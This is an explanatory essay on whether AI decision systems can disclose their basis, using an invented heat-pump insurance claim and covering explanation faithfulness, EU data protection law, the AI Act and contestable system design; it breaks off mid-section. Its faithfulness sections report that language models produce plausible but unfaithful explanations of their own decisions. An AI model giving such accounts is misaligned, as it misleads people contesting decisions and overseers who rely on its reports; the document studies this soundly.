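# Whether AI Systems Can Disclose What Their Decisions Are Based On

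## What an AI decision draws on

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large amount of text how to continue whatever text it receives. If it receives a case file and an instruction to decide, it continues with a decision, and with reasons if the instruction asks for them. Public bodies have begun to use language models in this way. *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?* (Pasquale, 2025) describes a plan by Nevada's employment department to have a Google system read the hearing transcripts and evidence in disputes over unemployment benefits and recommend a ruling, which a human referee then signs or revises. The department wanted to cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes.

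Contesting such a ruling means challenging it with reasons or evidence before someone who can change it. To do that, a person has to find out the ruling's basis, meaning the facts, rules and sources that could have changed the outcome if they had been different. With a language model, part of that basis may not be in any document.

### From training to a decision

A model consists of layers of simple processing units, and each connection between two units has a strength, called its weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers set the weights. In pre-training, they run billions or trillions of examples through the model, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. Post-training adjusts them again, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer. The model can then complete sentences about tax law or heat pumps, but it contains no record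 of which text each fact came from. If it tends to give heat pumps a lifespan of 15 years, for example, it has no record of which manual, sales page or forum post that number came from. Researchers call what a model learns this way its parametric knowledge, because weights are also called parameters.

The weights normally stay the same when someone uses the model, but the supplied context, which is all the text the model receives for one decision, varies from case to case. It includes the operator's instructions, the case file, stored notes about the user, and often passages found by a search. The model computes its output piece by piece from that text, the weights, and its own output so far.

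Searching a collection or the web and placing the results in the supplied context is known as retrieval. It lets developers bring in recent or specialised facts without repeating the training. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave the method its name and much of its vocabulary. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of up to 100 words, trained a search component to find passages for a question, and joined each passage to the question before a language model with 400 million weights answered. The index of passages was their "non-parametric memory", the weights of the language model their "parametric memory". In the simpler of their two versions, the probability of an answer y to a question x is roughly

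p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

where the sum runs over the retrieved passages z. The first factor measures how well a passage fits the question. The second is the probability that the language model gives to the answer when it receives the question and the passage together. The model's weights sit inside that second factor, so they contribute to every answer, whatever the search turns up. Most present systems put all the passages into one context and do without the sum, but the same holds for them.

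How much the weights contribute varies. The system that Lewis and colleagues built correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. A system can also start a phrase from a retrieved passage and finish it from the weights. When theirs wrote a quiz question about Hemingway, it drew on particular passages for the start of each book title, and then the influence of the passages evened out. Given only "The Sun", a version of the language model without retrieval completed the title *The Sun Also Rises* from its weights.

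Many current models also produce a reasoning trace, which is intermediate text written before the answer that improves their results on hard problems. The trace looks like a record of how the decision was made, but often neither the affected person nor the organisation that decides receives it. OpenAI states in *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, a guide to models it released for others to run, that its own hosted models do not currently offer the raw trace. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a study of European human rights cases, ran into the same limit because the provider of its closed model billed for substantial hidden reasoning but never returned the text.

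### An invented case: the heat pump

The following case is invented, and later sections use it again. An insurer's system, a language model with retrieval, has to value a destroyed heat pump. The owner bought it for €4,500, and it was ten years old. The search places five passages in the supplied context:

1. a policy clause that deducts for age over the "normal service life" of the item;
2. the invoice;
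3. an assessor's note on poor maintenance, which the decision never cites;
4. a web article about heat pumps that gives no lifespan;
5. a policy clause that has no bearing on the claim.

The system pays €1,500. The clause implies the calculation price × (1 − age ÷ service life), and the system took the service life to be 15 years: 4,500 × (1 − 10/15) = 1,500. No passage contains the figure 15. With the same policy, invoice and formula, a service life of 20 years gives €2,250, half as much again as the owner received, while 12 years gives €750 and 25 years gives €2,700. The payment therefore depends on a figure that the insurer has not disclosed and for which it holds no document.

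### Three kinds of basis

The owner can see the policy clause and the invoice. She can check whether the clause reads as the insurer claims and whether the price is right, and she can argue about what "normal" means.

The assessor's note is part of the hidden context, which is the supplied context that the affected person is not shown. The hidden context usually also includes the operator's instructions to the model and stored notes about a customer. All of this is text that the insurer has, or could have kept, so the obstacles to disclosing it are secrecy and a lack of records.

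The 15-year figure is parametric knowledge, so the insurer has no source to hand over. It can look for a table of service lives that agrees with the figure, but a table found afterwards would be evidence that the figure is right, not the source of it.

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) draws a related distinction between opacity caused by complexity, where even experts cannot follow the statistical inference, and opacity caused by deliberately withholding data, prompts and model internals under trade-secret and similar law. Both frustrate the affected person in much the same way, but they call for different remedies. An order to produce documents would disclose the assessor's note but would not help explain the 15 years.

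In practice, the kinds are harder to separate than they appear in this case. A passage in the supplied context may have no effect on the decision, as was probably true of passage 5, and a passage the decision never cites may still affect it. For example, a note about poor maintenance could have led the model to give a shorter life than it otherwise would have. The 15 years would then come partly from the weights and partly from a hidden document, but a reader could not tell this from the decision alone.

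Researchers who measure the split therefore tend to use a definition they can apply from outside. Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2025), in *Lost-in-the-Later*, break an answer into minimal factual statements and count a statement as contextual if the supplied text entails it, and as parametric otherwise. They gave six models up to 50 sentences from Wikipedia articles and asked them to write about the topic "with this information". Around 30% of the statements did not follow from the text. For the two reasoning models the share was closer to 45%, and the additions clustered towards the end of the answers. These were open-ended essays by models that newer ones have since replaced, so the percentages are a poor guide to a claims system in 2026. The test would still class "the normal service life is 15 years" as parametric. It would not show the owner how the model arrived at the figure, because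 Tao and colleagues say their parametric class includes memorised facts, spontaneous generalisations and new inferences. The model may have reproduced a number common in its training text, blended several, or in effect guessed.

*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2026) notes that a single model's weights can contain conflicting knowledge, and that models often ignore supplied text that contradicts what they learned. If the training text gave heat pumps 15 years in one place and 20 in another, the wording of the claim might determine which figure the system produced. Even with a 20-year table in its context, the system might not use it.

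The owner needs to know which facts would have changed the payment had they been different. In this invented file, the service life is the obvious one. Every decision by a language model is also parametric, since the model could not parse the policy clause without its weights, but she does not need an account of how it processes German or English.

### Right, plausible, faithful

Suppose the insurer explained the payment in its letter by saying that the pump was ten years old, that the assessor had found it poorly maintained, and that it had little value left. Many readers would accept that explanation.

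Whether €1,500 is the right amount depends on the policy and on how long such heat pumps normally last, not on the model's inner workings. The figure of 15 may well be correct. Tao and colleagues note more generally that a model can follow a supplied text that is inaccurate, and can give correct answers that aren't based on any supplied text.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) provides the standard terms for describing how the letter relates to the model. An explanation is plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the process by which the model reached its output. The hypothetical letter is plausible. If the assumed 15 years determined the result and the note had no effect, the letter is also unfaithful, and it would lead the owner to collect maintenance receipts that could not change the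 result.

Citations split in the same way. van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, give the example of a medical system that recalls a drug interaction from training and then attaches a document that happens to confirm it. The citation is correct, because the source supports the sentence, and unfaithful, because the model did not get the answer there. (How to test citations is a subject for a later section.)

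Language models easily produce plausible explanations of their own decisions. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) attributes this to training, in which developers use human-written text to optimise the models for human-like answers. Nothing comparable makes the explanations faithful, and the paper suggests that training on human approval may even make them less so. The Center for Progressive Reform compares the result to pretext in American administrative law, where the reason an agency states is not the reason it acted on.

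Jacovi and Goldberg think that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, since anyone who already understood the model would not need one. An explanation can even help its readers without being faithful. In their thought experiment, a system highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words and make better decisions, though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) therefore treats usefulness as a third quality, separate from plausibility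 and faithfulness.

Van Dort and Heuss hold that inputs and outputs alone cannot show that an explanation is faithful, because a model can produce identical text whether it took a fact from a document or from memory. They conclude that one has to look inside the model. That seems right for a single answer, but it is too strong when someone contests a decision, because the question then is what the decision depended on. If the claim is run again several times without the assessor's note and the payment consistently changes, that is evidence that the decision depended on the note, even if the evidence is incomplete and the model's internal workings remain unknown.

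Jacovi and Goldberg point out that no explanation can be perfectly faithful, because an explanation approximates the model's process and so loses information by definition. They call for explanations that are faithful enough for their use. A letter stating "we deducted ten years out of an assumed service life of 15" would leave out nearly everything about the computation, but it would meet that standard because it gives the owner what she needs to dispute the €750.

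### Whether such a basis can be disclosed well enough

The next section covers what the law requires an insurer or an agency to explain. People disagree about whether systems of this kind can meet those requirements at all.

In *Challenging the Machine*, Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) argue that deliberate design can keep advanced automated systems open to challenge, perhaps more so than present systems are. They draw on a workshop with officials, technology companies, academics and advocates. Their conditions are that the notice of a decision must let people understand how it was made and what they would have to present against it, and that the same inputs must produce the same output when the challenge is heard. They add in a footnote that some AI techniques may be incompatible with contestability and that, depending on the context, governments should not use them. Much of the disagreement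 is over whether language models are among those techniques.

*Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017), which predates the present models, lists reproducibility and freedom from social pressure as the strengths of AI, and the ability to explain a decision afterwards as the strength of humans. The insurer can run the heat-pump claim again with a 20-year service life written into the file, which nobody can do with an assessor's memory. *Potentials and challenges of large language models* goes further, identifying circumstances in which an administration can fulfil its duty to give reasons with AI-generated ones. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* takes a middle position. It treats opacity as a defect but accepts credible substitutes where explaining each decision is infeasible, such as published principles for the system, short reason letters for weighty decisions, and a predictable second look.

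By contrast, Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that trying to explain opaque models is likely to perpetuate bad practice, and that designers should build interpretable models from the start. Her examples come from criminal justice, healthcare and computer vision, and it is unclear what interpretable model could replace an opaque one for reading a messy claims file. Her advice mostly works for the heat pump, though, because the valuation is one line of arithmetic. An insurer could take the service life from a published table and use the opaque model only to read the file.

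Pasquale would object to many automated decisions even if the system perfectly disclosed what they were based on. He accepts automation for simple, low-stakes matters, provided that people can appeal to a person reasonably near in place and time. For many other decisions, he wants a human to have thought about the case. He relies on *Tickner v Chapman*, an Australian case about a minister who had made a decision based on a summary. One judge held that the minister had to apply his own mind to the representations. On this view, generated reasons cannot replace human thought about the case, even if they are accurate. Pasquale also worries that referees will sign generated reasons to keep their case numbers up.

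Some writers reply that this holds machines to a double standard, since a human assessor who puts down "15 years" from experience has no document either. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025), which discusses the charge, observes that people who ask "why?" about a rejected application want reasons that justify the decision, not merely a causal account of it. "The figure came from the model's training" would be a faithful answer but would not justify the figure, while a good industry table would justify it without having caused it. The human assessor can at least be questioned about where the 15 years came from, whereas a model asked the same question generates new text, which is open to the same doubts about faithfulness as the first.

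For the owner, the most valuable sentence in the letter would be the one stating that the 15-year figure is an assumption with no source on file. She would then know to look for the manufacturer's data. She would still need someone at the insurer with the power to change the figure to 20 and pay the difference. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) also calls for more than explanations, but for different reasons. It argues that to contest a decision, people also need to know which data about them the system used and whether equally good models would have decided differently, and they need a way to try a limited number of other inputs and add their own information.

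## What the affected person must be told

In the European Union, the duty to explain an automated decision comes mainly from data protection law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to controllers, the organisations that decide why and how to process someone's personal data. Articles 13 and 14 list what a controller must tell people unprompted, depending on whether it collected the data from them or elsewhere. Article 15 lists what it must provide when they ask. For certain automated decisions, all three articles require the controller to disclose that such decision-making exists, give "meaningful information about the logic involved", and explain its significance and envisaged consequences for the person.

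Article 22 determines which decisions those are. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, legislation authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A controller that relies on contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision.

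### Decisions that count as automated

A decision can still fall under Article 22 even if an employee signs it. In the SCHUFA case of 2023, the EU's highest court considered credit scores that a scoring company supplied to lenders. According to a paper of the Dutch parliament, under that ruling a decision is automated if its outcome depends mainly on an automatically generated probability, even if a human formally takes it. A European version of Nevada's plan, in which a referee signs a recommended ruling, would invite the same argument. That argument might fail, because a drafted ruling is not a probability score and the referee may really have read the file.

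In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for deactivating drivers' accounts. The French authority, CNIL, had received a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers. According to its notice *Automated decisions* (2026), Uber blocked accounts temporarily on suspicion of fraud, and temporarily or permanently because of low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found no human intervention in these decisions, which left blocked drivers unable to earn through the platform. Reuters' *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (2026) reports that Uber said it would appeal and denies ever having automated permanent deactivations. According to Reuters, Uber also calls the fine disproportionate, since low ratings led to the deactivation of only 126 drivers in Europe in 2021.

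PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) reports two separate findings. Uber breached the prohibition on fully automated decisions, and it failed to inform drivers adequately about those decisions. Better explanations might have avoided the second finding, but they would not have made the automated decisions lawful.

### The phone contract in Dun & Bradstreet

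*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union, is the leading judgment on what an explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The customer complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company challenged the order, citing trade secrets, and lost.

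It had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The information it sent her also included a score that showed very good credit standing, although the operator had turned her down for insufficient creditworthiness. In the terms of the previous section, the explanation appeared unfaithful as well as thin.

The Vienna court that had to enforce the order asked an expert what the company should hand over. The expert listed CK's personal data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. To let her verify all this, the expert also wanted a list of scores that the same calculation had produced in the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR requires.

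The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" in using her personal data to reach the result. It based this largely on the purpose of the right, which is mainly to let people state their view of an automated decision and contest it. They cannot do this properly without understanding the reasons for the decision.

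That purpose also explains why a formula does not suffice. Someone who receives an equation full of unexplained variables cannot tell which of them to dispute. The Court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. Nor can a controller avoid explaining by pointing to the complexity of its system. The Court suggested that, for profiling of this kind, it could be enough to tell the person how far different personal data would have changed the result. (A later section covers such counterfactual explanations.)

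The words "actually applied" bring the legal standard close to faithfulness. If the real assessment differed from the "equal weighting" account, the company had to explain how it reached the real result. A letter that gives reasons the system did not use would therefore not meet the standard, even if it were readable.

CK got little help in checking the explanation herself, though. The Vienna court had asked whether the information must be extensive enough for her to determine its accuracy. The Advocate General, who advises the Court before it rules, proposed a test that would have helped her somewhat. AlgoSoc (2024) reports that he asked whether she could objectively verify that the method and criteria were consistent with the result and led to it. The judgment cites several nearby passages of his opinion but does not repeat that test. It notes that CK can check her personal data through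 the ordinary right of access. If she doubts the account of the method, she will in practice need an authority or a court.

### Trade secrets

Austrian law generally denied people access to their personal data where access would compromise a business or trade secret. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion. A controller that considers part of the explanation secret must give that part to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person receives. The same procedure applies if the explanation contains other people's personal data. Secrecy can limit what the person learns, but it should not be a reason to withhold everything.

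Under EU law, information is a trade secret if it is not generally known or readily accessible to people who normally deal with that kind of information, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. An insurer's instructions to its model might qualify. An assumption that heat pumps last 15 years probably would not, because people in the trade discuss service lives openly and the insurer can hardly have taken steps to protect a figure it never wrote down.

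### The Dutch draft guidance

In April 2026 the Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published 31 pages of draft guidance on how to meet these duties. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes its main distinction. A general explanation covers the decision-making process, all categories of personal data that may go into it and the aggregate weight of the factors. The organisation should provide it without being asked, usually before the decision. A specific explanation concerns one person's decision and is available on request. It has to include:

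- the personal data that served as factors in the decision;
- the essential elements of the algorithm, such as the weights in this decision, the steps taken, and intermediate results such as scores or categories;
- how the data relate to the outcome.

The organisation normally has one month to respond, and can take two more for complex requests if it tells the person within the first month. The authority recommends giving the explanation in layers, with a short overview first and details that people can click through to. It also cites an Amsterdam ruling that words such as "may", "could" and "possibly" are too unclear for an explanation. If an organisation limits the explanation to protect trade secrets or to stop people gaming the system, the authority expects it to have a concrete interest in doing so, rather than a general concern. The organisation must also tell the person that it has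 limited the explanation and why.

The draft also places models on a scale from insightful to opaque (PPC Land, 2026). A formula for house prices in Groningen, €100,000 plus €5,000 per square metre, is at the insightful end. Anyone can follow it because the output changes in proportion to the input, always in the same direction, and few factors interact. Large decision trees and regressions with many variables fall in the middle, and an organisation has to do extra work to make them transparent. Some neural networks can also be made partly transparent with techniques that estimate the weight of each factor or show which different data would have changed the outcome. The draft mentions a Finnish man who learned, after an automatic loan refusal, that he would have received the loan if he had been a woman or a native Swedish speaker.

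The authority sees no technique yet that sufficiently explains an automated decision made by an opaque model. It reaches a similar conclusion about the available techniques in general, citing an interdisciplinary study that found none complete enough to let a person check the decision. It also does not accept a language model's explanation of itself as valid. An organisation that wants to use an opaque model must determine before deployment whether it can meet its duty to explain.

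This guidance is not binding law, and it may change. According to CPDP's *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, the programme entry for a May 2026 conference workshop, the authority planned to publish the guidance later that year. No final version appears to have come out by early October, but anyone relying on the draft should check for one.

### How complete an explanation has to be

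The strictest reading of the Dutch position would bar language models from most decisions under Article 22. A language model with billions of weights is very different from the Groningen formula, and nobody can describe everything that happens inside it.

The opposing view is that the law never required that. CDBF's legal commentary *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* takes this view in its title, which evidently means that the company need not disclose the algorithm, though it has to explain it. The judgment supports this reading. The Court of Justice of the European Union quoted earlier European guidelines under which a controller need not give a complex explanation of its algorithms or disclose the full algorithm, and it rejected an exhaustive list of steps as unhelpful. If it can be enough to tell people how other data would have changed the result, a controller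 could in principle meet the duty by testing the system from outside, without a technical reconstruction.

The opposing view seems right about the amount of detail, but even a two-sentence explanation has to describe accurately what the system applied. With the Groningen formula, the organisation can read this directly from the formula. With a language model it has to run tests, and the results may be unstable, because a small change in the wording of a file may change the outcome for no reason that anyone could sensibly give the affected person. An organisation would have a fair case under the judgment if it had found a stable answer through such tests, but not if it had only asked the model to summarise its reasons.

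The scale also rates whole models, whereas a single decision can have both simple and opaque parts. In the heat-pump case, if the service life is 15 years, the payment for a pump bought at €4,500 is 4,500 − 300 × age, which is as simple as the house-price formula. How the model arrived at 15 years is opaque.

### The AI Act and the 2026 amendments

The EU's AI Act adds a right that does not depend on full automation. Under Article 86, as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*, a person can obtain from the deployer, the organisation using the system, "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions that a deployer takes on the basis of output from most of the high-risk systems in the Act's Annex III, if they have legal or similarly significant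 effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers, stresses that the right applies even with a human in the loop. Annex III includes systems for assessing eligibility for public benefits, creditworthiness, and risk and pricing in life and health insurance, but does not list property insurance claims.

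The date when Article 86 begins to apply is harder to establish than it should be. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) reports that an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. The regulation postpones Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* adds that it does not change the dates of obligations it does not specifically address. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the amendments on artificialintelligenceact.eu go straight from Article 77 to Article 95, leaving its wording unchanged. The right has therefore applied since the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026, if the amendments are read literally.

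However, Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies systems as high-risk is in Section 1 of Chapter III, which the Omnibus postponed. It is difficult to see how the right could work before that rule applies. Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) lists the requirements for Annex III systems under 2 December 2027 and does not list Article 86 separately. The text in EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows that the Act applies to most systems already in use by the start date of Chapter III only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The better reading therefore seems to be that the right applies to new systems from December 2027, but a cautious deployer would be ready to answer requests now.

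None of this postpones the GDPR duties. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, the AI Act leaves the GDPR unaffected, apart from two provisions on special uses of personal data. The Commission has proposed a separate Digital Omnibus that would amend the GDPR itself. It would let a controller treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even where a human could have made it, so more decisions could be automated under Article 22. In July 2026 the proposal still had to go through the legislative process, according to Addleshaw Goddard (2026), so the current Article 22 applies until legislators change it.

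### American notice rules

The United States has no general counterpart to Article 15, but it has older rules for particular decisions. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. Saying only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The official commentary requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, even if the applicant would not see how a factor relates to creditworthiness. This requirement is close to the European "actually applied" standard, and it applies whether a person or a computer made the decision.

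Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a company that refuses someone credit or an insurance policy because of a consumer report must name the agency that supplied the report and tell the person how to get a copy and dispute errors. These duties depend on the source of the information, so they don't cover a fact that a model learned in training, because no reporting agency supplied it.

California's privacy regulations on automated decision-making technology apply from January 2027 to businesses that already use it for significant decisions. People will be able to ask for enough information about the technology's logic to understand how it processed their personal information to produce its output. The rules cover decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare, and apply only to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making.

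Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, went further in one respect. After an adverse decision in fields including insurance, the deployer would have had to state the principal reasons, how the system contributed, and the types and sources of data it processed. Legislators have since postponed the start, and the rules due in 2027 may differ from the 2024 wording, so an organisation should work from the current text.

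### A checklist for the disclosure

The following checks combine these duties. No single law imposes all of them, and most of the laws do not clearly require the check on where each decisive fact came from.

| Check | Main ground |
|---|---|
| May the organisation automate this decision, and does the person know that it did? | GDPR Articles 13–15 and 22 |
| Does the person know what role the system had and whether a human reviewed the result? | AI Act Article 86; GDPR Article 22 |
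| Does the disclosure identify the personal data that counted, with their values? | GDPR Article 15; Dutch draft |
| Does it give the rule actually applied, with any assumed value that turned the data into the result? | *Dun & Bradstreet*; Dutch draft |
| Does it identify what mattered most, or what would have changed the result? | *Dun & Bradstreet*; Regulation B |
| Does it give the source of each decisive fact, or admit that there is none on file? | Colorado's 2024 text for data sources; otherwise the purpose of contesting |
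| If the organisation withheld anything, does the person know this, the reason, and where to complain? | *Dun & Bradstreet*; Dutch draft |
| Does the person know who can change the decision and how to reach them? | GDPR Article 22 |
| Is the wording short, plain and definite? | GDPR Article 12; Dutch draft |

### Whether the insurer must disclose the 15 years

If the insurer's system set the €1,500 payment for the heat pump without human review, the GDPR duty depends on whether Article 22 covers the decision. The invoice and the age of the pump relate to an identifiable owner, so they are probably her personal data. It is less clear whether a dispute over €750 is significant enough for Article 22 to apply. CK was refused a contract that cost only €10 a month, but nobody had asked the Court to decide whether that refusal was significant. The insurer could also argue that Article 22 doesn't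 apply because it concerns judgments about people and the system judged a heat pump.

If Article 22 applies, the insurer's best argument for not disclosing the 15-year figure is that it is a general fact about heat pumps, not personal data. Much of the judgment supports this argument. The Court of Justice of the European Union repeatedly refers to the use of personal data, and at one point requires only that people can understand which of their data the controller used. On that reading, a letter that mentions the price and the age and explains that older equipment is worth less might be enough.

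The argument for disclosure is stronger. The Court also accepted that the "logic" of a decision can concern personal data together with other data. Its non-binding press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that people must understand how the controller used their data. The system has to divide the pump's age of ten years by a service life to produce a payment, so the service life is part of the procedure the system applied. It also fits what the Dutch draft calls an intermediate step. An owner who isn't told the service life could check the invoice and the subtraction, find both correct, and never learn that the disputed figure was somewhere else.

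The insurer could hardly withhold the figure anyway if it gave the kind of explanation the Court suggested. It would tell the owner that she would have received €1,800 for a nine-year-old pump. She could then work out that each year of the pump's age reduced the payment by €300, and divide €4,500 by €300 to get 15.

So where Article 22 applies, the insurer should have to disclose the 15-year service life, although *Dun & Bradstreet* did not concern a figure of this kind and a court could disagree. It is less certain that the law requires the insurer to add that it has no source for the figure. Article 15 requires the controller to disclose any available information about the source of personal data it did not collect from the person, but a general service life is not personal data. The insurer should still admit in the letter that it has no source, because this shows her what to dispute.

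She can probably get a copy of the contents of the assessor's note by asking for her data, because the note concerns her pump and her claim. The assessor's name can be removed if necessary. The letter should give poor maintenance as a reason if the note affected the payment, but not otherwise.

Outside Article 22, she has much less to rely on. The AI Act's list does not include her type of claim, and the American credit and consumer-report rules would not apply to a payment under an existing property policy. She would depend on insurance law and the contract, which may entitle her to ask how the insurer calculated a "normal service life".

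If the system returned only the amount, the insurer can't tell from it whether the system assumed a service life of 15 years. A rule that pays one third of the price for any old appliance would also produce €1,500, so an insurer that writes "15 years" because the arithmetic fits would be guessing. To know, it would have needed the system to set and record the service life as a separate value before calculating the payment.

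## Setting up the system so that its decisions can be reconstructed

The insurer can tell the owner which service life its system used only if the system produced that figure as a separate value and someone stored it. Nobody can arrange this after the claim, because it depends on how much of the decision the designers leave to the language model and on what the organisation records while the system runs.

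Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable*, distinguish systems that are contestable by design from opaque ones. People can inspect and edit the parts of the first kind, but they can contest the decisions of the second only from outside, through approximate explanations, audits and appeals. Landau and colleagues say that when a government decision can harm people, designers must choose a technique that those people or their representatives can understand. They also want designers to consider not automating the decision, and to build in a way to abandon the automation if a deployed system proves too hard to contest.

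### Letting a published rule decide

In the most cautious design, the model only reads the file and fills in a form with the purchase price, the age and the type of appliance. Ordinary software then values the appliance by looking up its service life in a published table and applying the formula. If the table gives 20 years, the payment is €2,250. Anyone with the form and the table can repeat the calculation on paper. The owner can argue that the model misread the invoice, that it picked the wrong row of the table, or that the table is wrong, and she can find evidence on each point.

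This design still lets in some parametric knowledge. Picking the row takes some knowledge of heat pumps, and the file may not say what kind of pump it was. Designers can limit the problem by requiring a quotation from the file for every entry in the form. A simple program can then reject any entry whose quotation isn't in the file. The program can't check whether the quotation supports the entry, but a person can do so quickly.

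The more serious limit is that many decisions can't be reduced to a table. An insurer can publish service lives, but an agency deciding whether a worker had good reason to quit has to weigh circumstances that no table covers. A table is also crude, because it gives the same payment for a neglected pump as for a well-kept one unless the insurer also publishes a deduction for poor maintenance. The assessor's note would then be a disclosed input to the decision, and the owner could respond to it.

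### Restricting the model to the file

A second design leaves the decision to the model but instructs it to rely only on the supplied documents and to abstain if they don't settle the question. In the heat-pump case, the right output would be that the policy refers to a normal service life but no document gives one. A claims handler would then have to supply a figure and its source, so the unsupported assumption would be questioned before anyone underpaid the owner.

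However, a model instructed to use only the supplied text can still draw on what it learned in training. The models that Tao and colleagues tested added much that the supplied text did not contain. The prompt neither forbade outside knowledge nor invited the models to abstain, so a stricter instruction might well do better, but it would not guarantee that a model uses only the text. To abstain, the model has to detect that a fact is missing, and it may instead fill in "15 years" while paraphrasing the clause. The next section covers ways to test for this.

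Abstention also costs money, because staff have to deal with every case the model returns. If the instruction is too strict, the model will return claims that any reader of the file could have settled. An organisation that bought the system to cut hours of work to minutes will be tempted to relax the instruction, and it may first lose the abstentions that protect people like the owner. The insurer should log how often the system abstains and investigate any sudden fall.

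### Using a model that people can read

Rudin's alternative is to avoid opaque models for serious decisions. *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) quotes her point that interpretable models "provide their own explanations, which are faithful to what the model actually computes". In a small decision tree, for example, the branches that a case passed through are the reason for the result, so no second system is needed to explain it.

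An insurer could fit such a model to its past settlements. If the model found that heat pumps lose 6% of their price per year, the owner would receive €1,800 for her ten-year-old pump. She could read the 6% directly, and the insurer could identify the settlements it came from, which it cannot do for the 15 years. If those settlements were too low, the model would repeat the error, but she or a regulator could examine the records and show it.

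A person or a program still has to turn the messy claims file into table entries. If a language model does that, the result is close to the extraction design, except that the insurer has learned its rule from past cases instead of writing it. A written rule has the advantage that people can argue about it before it applies to anyone.

### Computing a result from scored arguments

Some decisions require weighing reasons against each other. Researchers in computational argumentation have built systems that do this with explicit reasons. A language model writes arguments for and against a claim and gives each argument a base score between 0 and 1. A fixed formula then combines these into a final score for the claim. ArgLLMs, the version by Freedman and colleagues, accepts the claim if its final score exceeds 0.5.

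Their main formula, known as DF-QuAD, first combines all the attacking arguments into one strength A and all the supporting arguments into one strength S. For arguments with strengths v₁, v₂ and so on, the combined strength is

1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)…

so a single argument keeps its own strength, and a side without arguments has strength 0. If the claim starts with base score b, its final score is

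- b − b × (A − S), if the attack is stronger;
- b + (1 − b) × (S − A), if the support is stronger;
- b, if they are equal.

For example, the claim that the insurer should use a service life of 20 years starts with a neutral base score of 0.5. The model writes an argument against the claim, that heat pumps normally last about 15 years, and scores it 0.6. It also writes an argument for it, that the manufacturer advertises 20 years, and scores that argument 0.3. The final score is 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.3) = 0.35, so the system rejects the claim.

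If the owner shows that the 15 years applies to an older type of pump, and a reviewer cuts the attacking argument to 0.2, the support becomes stronger than the attack. The score rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.2) = 0.55, and the system accepts the claim. The owner could instead have added evidence, such as a test report. With this second supporting argument at 0.5 and the original attack unchanged, the combined support is 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65, and the final score is 0.525.

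Freedman and colleagues prove that challenges of this kind never move the final score in the wrong direction. Raising the score of an argument in the claim's favour, or adding such an argument, cannot lower the final score. No one can promise this for a challenge typed into a chatbot. However, a challenge may not change the final score at all. If two arguments against a claim both have a score of 1, the owner could refute one completely and the combined attack would still be 1. A different formula, in the paper's supplement, satisfies a stricter version of the guarantee. Even when the final score changes, it may not cross 0.5. The proof also covers only the arithmetic, so a reviewer still has to decide whether the owner's evidence justifies cutting a score from 0.6 to 0.2.

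### Where the scores come from

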